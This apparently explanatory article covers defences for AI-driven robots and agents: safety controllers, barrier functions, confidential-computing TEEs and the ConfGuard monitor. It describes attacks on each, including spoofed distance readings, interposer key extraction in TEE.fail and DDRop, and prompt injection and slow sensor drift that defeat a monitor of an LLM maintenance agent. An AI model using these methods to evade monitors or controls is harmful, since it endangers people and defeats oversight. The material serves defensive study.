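The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network or another device, though it excludes some products covered by separate rules, such as cars. It requires manufacturers to protect data, commands, programs and configuration from unauthorised changes. That wording seems broad enough to include conversion constants. Manufacturers must also provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

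Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. A demonstration by researchers, such as the Bluetooth attack on Unitree's robots, doesn't trigger this duty by itself.

The Act also affects who deals with a flaw in a free engine. Volunteers who publish code without selling it generally don't have a manufacturer's duties. A company that builds their engine into a robot has to check the engine's security, report any vulnerability it finds to the maintainers, and deal with the vulnerability in its own product even if the maintainers never reply.

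## Can one part limit the damage when another is captured?

Updates and legal duties reduce the number of flaws, but an attacker may still capture one part of a system before anyone repairs it. The other parts can limit the damage only if the attacker can't change them too. For example, OpenVLA's bins limit each movement, which restrains an attacker who has altered only the weights, but not one who can also change the end values of the range the bins cover.

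Recomputing outputs on a second, trusted engine works only if the attacker doesn't also control that engine, and signing firmware works only if the attacker doesn't control the signing key. The same is true of devices that restrain a captured engine and hardware that protects an engine from a captured computer, which work only if the attacker doesn't control them too.

### Limits and stops in the machine

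A safety controller is a separate, simpler mechanism that blocks or limits commands regardless of the model's output. To enforce a speed limit, it measures a joint's position many times a second, calculates the speed and cuts the motor's power if the speed is too high. It can limit force in the same way, using a force sensor or the motor's current. An emergency stop is simpler still, because pressing the button triggers a stop without any decision by the model.

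In the earlier example of a compromised device controller that multiplied every movement by five, a safety controller with a speed limit of 25 cm per second would stop the arm on the third swing. It would not stop the attacker who added 1 cm to every movement, because that arm never moves fast.

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers complete installations. In February 2025, ISO (2025) replaced the 2011 edition of Part 1. The new edition covers emergency stops, monitored speed limits, and limits on stopping time and distance. For robots that work near people, it also covers limits on power and force, and monitoring of the distance between robot and person.

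The new Part 1 also adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect the robot's safety and has a section on setting the parameters of safety functions. An attacker who can change these parameters, for example by raising a speed limit from 25 to 250 cm per second, doesn't need to break the safety controller. The standard applies to workplaces that exclude the public, so it doesn't cover a humanoid robot in someone's home.

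### How fast a robot may approach a person

A robot that moves at speed *v* and brakes at *a* travels another *v*² / (2*a*) before it stops. To stop before it reaches a person at distance *d*, it must keep to

*v* < √(2 × *a* × *d*)

If the robot can brake at 2 m/s² and is 1 metre from the person, it must stay below √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 metres per second. At a distance of 25 cm, the limit falls to 1 metre per second.

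These limits assume the brakes act at once and the person stands still. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the limit at 1 metre falls to about 1.8 metres per second. If the person is also walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, it falls to about 0.8 metres per second.

### A simple controller that takes over

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the Simplex arrangement in the 1990s to let engineers use a complicated controller without proving that it is safe. The complicated controller, which could be a robot model, normally runs the machine. The backup is a much simpler controller that engineers can test thoroughly. A third program selects which of the two controls the machine.

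Before passing on a command, this third program calculates where the machine would be one step later and whether the simple controller could still keep it safe from there. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a person, moves at 1 metre per second and receives a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds. It would then be about 0.90 metres away and need 0.30 metres to stop, so the program allows the command.

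At 1.9 metres per second, the same command would leave the robot 0.81 metres away when it needs 1 metre to stop. The program therefore rejects the command, and the simple controller brakes immediately. The robot stops with about 10 cm to spare. If the program had waited until the robot was unsafe, braking would have been too late.

The simple controller needs a safe state it can reach. For a wheeled robot, this may just mean stopping, but a humanoid that loses power can fall on someone.

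### Control barrier functions

Simplex takes control away from the model completely. A control barrier function lets the model continue but trims its commands. For the approaching robot, engineers could use

*h* = *d* − *v*² / (2*a*)

This is the distance that would remain if the robot braked as hard as it could. The robot can still stop in time if *h* is zero or more. The controller permits only commands that satisfy

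rate of change of *h* ≥ −*γ* × *h*

where *γ* is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The spare distance may shrink, but it has to shrink more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. For this robot, the inequality limits the acceleration *u* to

*u* ≤ *a* × (*γ* × *h* / *v* − 1)

The table shows the limit at a distance of 1 metre, with *γ* set to 1 per second. A negative number means the robot has to brake.

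| Speed towards the person | Spare distance | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.94 m | 1.75 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.75 m | −0.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.44 m | −1.4 m/s² |
| 2.0 m/s | 0 m | −2 m/s² |

If the model's command exceeds the limit, the controller uses the closest permitted value. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how often a robot satisfies the inequality and how quickly its hardware interlocks respond.

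The calculation depends on the measured distance being correct. If the distance comes from software on the captured engine's computer, the attacker can report 3 metres when the person is 1 metre away. The controller would then allow speeds up to about 3.5 metres per second. Even if the robot braked fully from that speed, it would hit the person at about 2.8 metres per second. The safety controller therefore needs its own distance sensor, connected so that the engine can't interfere with it.

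### Harmful actions within the limits

A robot can do harm without moving fast or pressing hard. In Sun and colleagues' tests, models accepted requests to put a can of compressed air on a burner and to mix bleach with ammonia. A safety controller that checks only speed and force would not flag either movement, because the danger comes from what the containers hold.

A filter for harmful text can miss such cases too, so Feng and colleagues recommend checking whether an action is physically safe and whether it makes sense in context. The second check is much harder to build into a simple device because it requires recognising objects and knowing what they do. A learned model could do this, but an attacker might mislead the checker as well.

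ISO's standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can show only that a particular application is suitable for working alongside people. A robot arm that is safe holding a sponge may not be safe holding a knife.

### Triton, an attack on the safety system

A separate safety controller can also be the target. In 2017, attackers installed the Triton malware at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, which were separate from the controllers that ran the plant and were meant to shut it down if conditions became dangerous.

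The attackers got into a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers. From there, the Triton malware could read and replace the controllers' programs. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block such changes, but staff had left it in the position that allowed them.

A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack. The controllers' redundant processors detected a mismatch and shut down part of the plant, which led to an investigation. Nobody has established what the attackers planned to do next. They could have caused more shutdowns, or disabled the safety controllers and then used the ordinary controllers to create dangerous conditions.

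The plant's safety controllers did not run a learned model, but a robot's safety controller could have the same weakness if the engine's computer can reprogram it. A key switch is a good defense because no network message can turn it, but it only works if staff turn it back after maintenance.

### Protecting the engine from its own computer

A safety controller limits what a captured engine can do to the outside world. A model's owner may instead worry that an attacker or a dishonest operator controls the computer the engine runs on and can read the weights or change the calculations.

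A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the area's memory with keys the operating system never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that extends this protection to GPUs. Intel's TDX protects a virtual machine on the main processor, NVIDIA's technology protects the GPU, and the connection between them is encrypted. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), the GPU's protection can't operate without the protected virtual machine, so a flaw in the Intel or AMD technology that protects the virtual machine can also put the GPU's data at risk.

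The owner of the weights can use remote attestation to check the environment before sending them. When the environment starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that the owner can trace to the manufacturer. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the engine they approved, then sends the key that decrypts the weights only if both checks pass.

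The owner still has to trust the processor's manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the company's version, lists AMD's manufacturing, key management and security firmware among what must be sound. It also explains that attestation shows which code the processor loaded, but not whether it is correct. If an approved copy of vLLM had the video flaw described earlier, an attacker could use a malicious video to run code inside the TEE, where the weights are readable.

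### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with and without protection. On NVIDIA's B200 GPUs, well-configured software generated text about 1–3% more slowly with protection, while standard software could be 30–40% slower. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10–13%.

Much of the avoidable delay comes from the instructions that tell the GPU to start a calculation. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In one test with about 181 instructions per step, protection increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. Combining the instructions into one reduced the increase to 4%.

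*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger slowdowns on an older GPU. The wait for the first token grew by 22% for one model and 28% for another. The paper also reports that tokens per second fell by 17.7% and 21.1%, but it calculates these percentages by dividing the difference by the slower speed. Relative to the normal speed, the drops were 15% and 17%.

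The two studies used different hardware and software, so their results don't contradict each other. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in a low figure, but they report the settings they used. Even the larger slowdown might be acceptable for a robot. If protection made each calculation take 20% longer, OpenVLA would produce five commands a second instead of six.

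### Physical attacks on protected servers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published several attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | What the interposer does | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap, September 2025 | Reads encrypted data from DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Makes different addresses lead to the same place in memory | Under €50 |
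| TEE.fail, October 2025 | Reads encrypted data from newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop, September 2026 | Discards data on its way to DDR5 memory | Under $200 |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes to obtain a key for signing false attestations. Battering RAM, which KU Leuven researchers helped develop, also worked against older memory. KU Leuven describes how it extracted sensitive data from protected servers.

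*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to current server memory. The attack works because server TEEs encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time. To sign an attestation, a program uses a secret number, which it processes a few bits at a time by looking up entries in a table. The attacker records the encrypted form of each entry and later recognises which ones the program reads. If the program handled four bits at a time, the table would have 16 entries, and 64 lookups would reveal a 256-bit number.

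Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could sign false reports for software running without protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU programs outside the TEE. A model owner who relied on such a report would send the attacker the key to the weights.

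DDRop works even though the attacker can't read the encrypted data. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a circuit that causes a transmission error during a memory write and suppresses the error message. The memory module ignores the write, so the processor later reads the old data, which decrypts correctly and shows no sign of being out of date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to put a protected virtual machine into a debugging mode and forge its attestation. According to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, the effect on AMD's technology is more limited, and the attacker needs control of the server's software as well as brief physical access.

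A software update can't easily fix these weaknesses, because the encryption is built into the processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's earlier technology for personal computers resisted attacks like TEE.fail because it changed the encryption with every write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel dropped this protection when it increased the protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. OpenVLA's 14 gigabytes of weights would not have fit in 512 megabytes.

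Intel and AMD say that their technologies were never meant to stop an attacker with this kind of physical access. That is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an ordinary attestation doesn't show where the computer is or who can open it. The paper proposes adding a second signed report in which the cloud provider confirms that the machine is in its data centre. The owner then has to trust the provider's physical security, although TEEs were supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

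A location check doesn't protect the computer inside a stolen robot. Many small computers have memory soldered to the board, which would make it harder to insert a circuit, but the published attacks don't show how well such computers would resist.

### Attacks by the host's own software

Other attacks on TEEs need no physical access, so a remote attacker who has captured the host could use them. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which breaks AMD's protection while the computer starts. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that AMD's security processor has to write a table of who may use each part of memory, but the host's startup firmware can redirect these writes so they never reach it. The security processor still reports success, and the host can then read and change the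 protected memory.

AMD assumed that this firmware might be malicious, but its design still let the firmware control the routing that the protection depended on. AMD has released updates. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026), from the project that also published Fabricked, described another attack on the same routing. This attack sends the security processor's data to a device the attacker controls.

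An update may not restore trust in an older chip. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how an attacker can use software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP derive their attestation keys. The attacker has to run code on outdated security firmware once. With the secret, they could presumably sign reports that list the firmware as current.

### Checking decisions against physical evidence

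In some machines, a separate monitor can use facts about how the machine behaves to check whether a decision makes sense, which speed limits and TEEs do not do. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) presents such a monitor, built for an AI agent that schedules maintenance. The agent reads sensor data, consults manuals and orders repairs. An attacker might put false instructions in a manual or alter the sensor data.

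A separate program estimates how many more operating cycles an engine will last. ConfGuard's first check uses the fact that this number should not rise and should fall by at most one per cycle. If earlier estimates imply that 70 cycles remain, a new estimate of 20 is implausible. The monitor then abstains, meaning it stops the agent from deciding and asks a person.

The other check sets the urgency of maintenance from the estimate and its margin of error, about 28 cycles either way. It calls for immediate maintenance if the highest plausible value is below 25 cycles, no action if the lowest is above 60, and an inspection otherwise. An estimate of 70 gives a range of about 42 to 98, which calls for an inspection. If a false manual entry leads the agent to order an immediate replacement instead, the monitor rejects the order. The agent gets one more attempt before the case goes to a person.

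Arunkumar and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the program that makes the estimates, the monitor's code, the monitor's limits or the data used to set those limits. They recommend running the monitor separately from the agent. To keep false alarms to an average of 5%, the operator needs complete records from at least 19 similar machines under normal conditions.

The main tests used simulated data from 100 aircraft engines, with the language model Qwen3-14B as the agent. The table compares the monitor with simply giving the agent the rules in a prompt.

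| Attack | Success with the prompt only | Success with ConfGuard |
|---|---|---|
| False instructions about urgency | 29% | 0% |
| False instructions about parts, technicians or dates | 18% | 16% |
| Altered sensor data | 54% | 12% |

The paper acknowledges that the 0% follows from the design, because the monitor rejects any urgency that differs from its own. The monitor doesn't check part numbers, so it barely affects attacks on them. Adding a monitor that tracks where information came from stopped those attacks.

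Using only the check on urgency raised the success rate of the sensor attack to 88%. The false data changed the monitor's answer, and the monitor changed the agent's cautious decisions to match. A check that relies on data the attacker controls can therefore make an attack more likely to succeed than if there were no check.

A patient attacker can exploit the first check in a similar way, by making each false estimate only slightly too low. The monitor accepts the estimate and uses it to judge the next one. In an idealised version of this attack, the attacker could trigger false maintenance orders for 64% of the readings from healthy engines. When the monitor judged estimates only against a reference value updated at inspections every 25 cycles, the share fell to 48%. With inspections every 50 cycles, it rose to 66% because the reference became too old.

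An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working has an easier task. Arunkumar and colleagues made the sensor data look implausible, which forced the monitor to abstain in 96% of cases. The agent took almost no wrong actions, but people had to make nearly all the decisions. The attack is easy to notice because normal engines rarely cause so many abstentions. The researchers suggest limiting how many cases each machine can send to people, but they haven't tested this, and the operator would still need a rule for cases above the limit.
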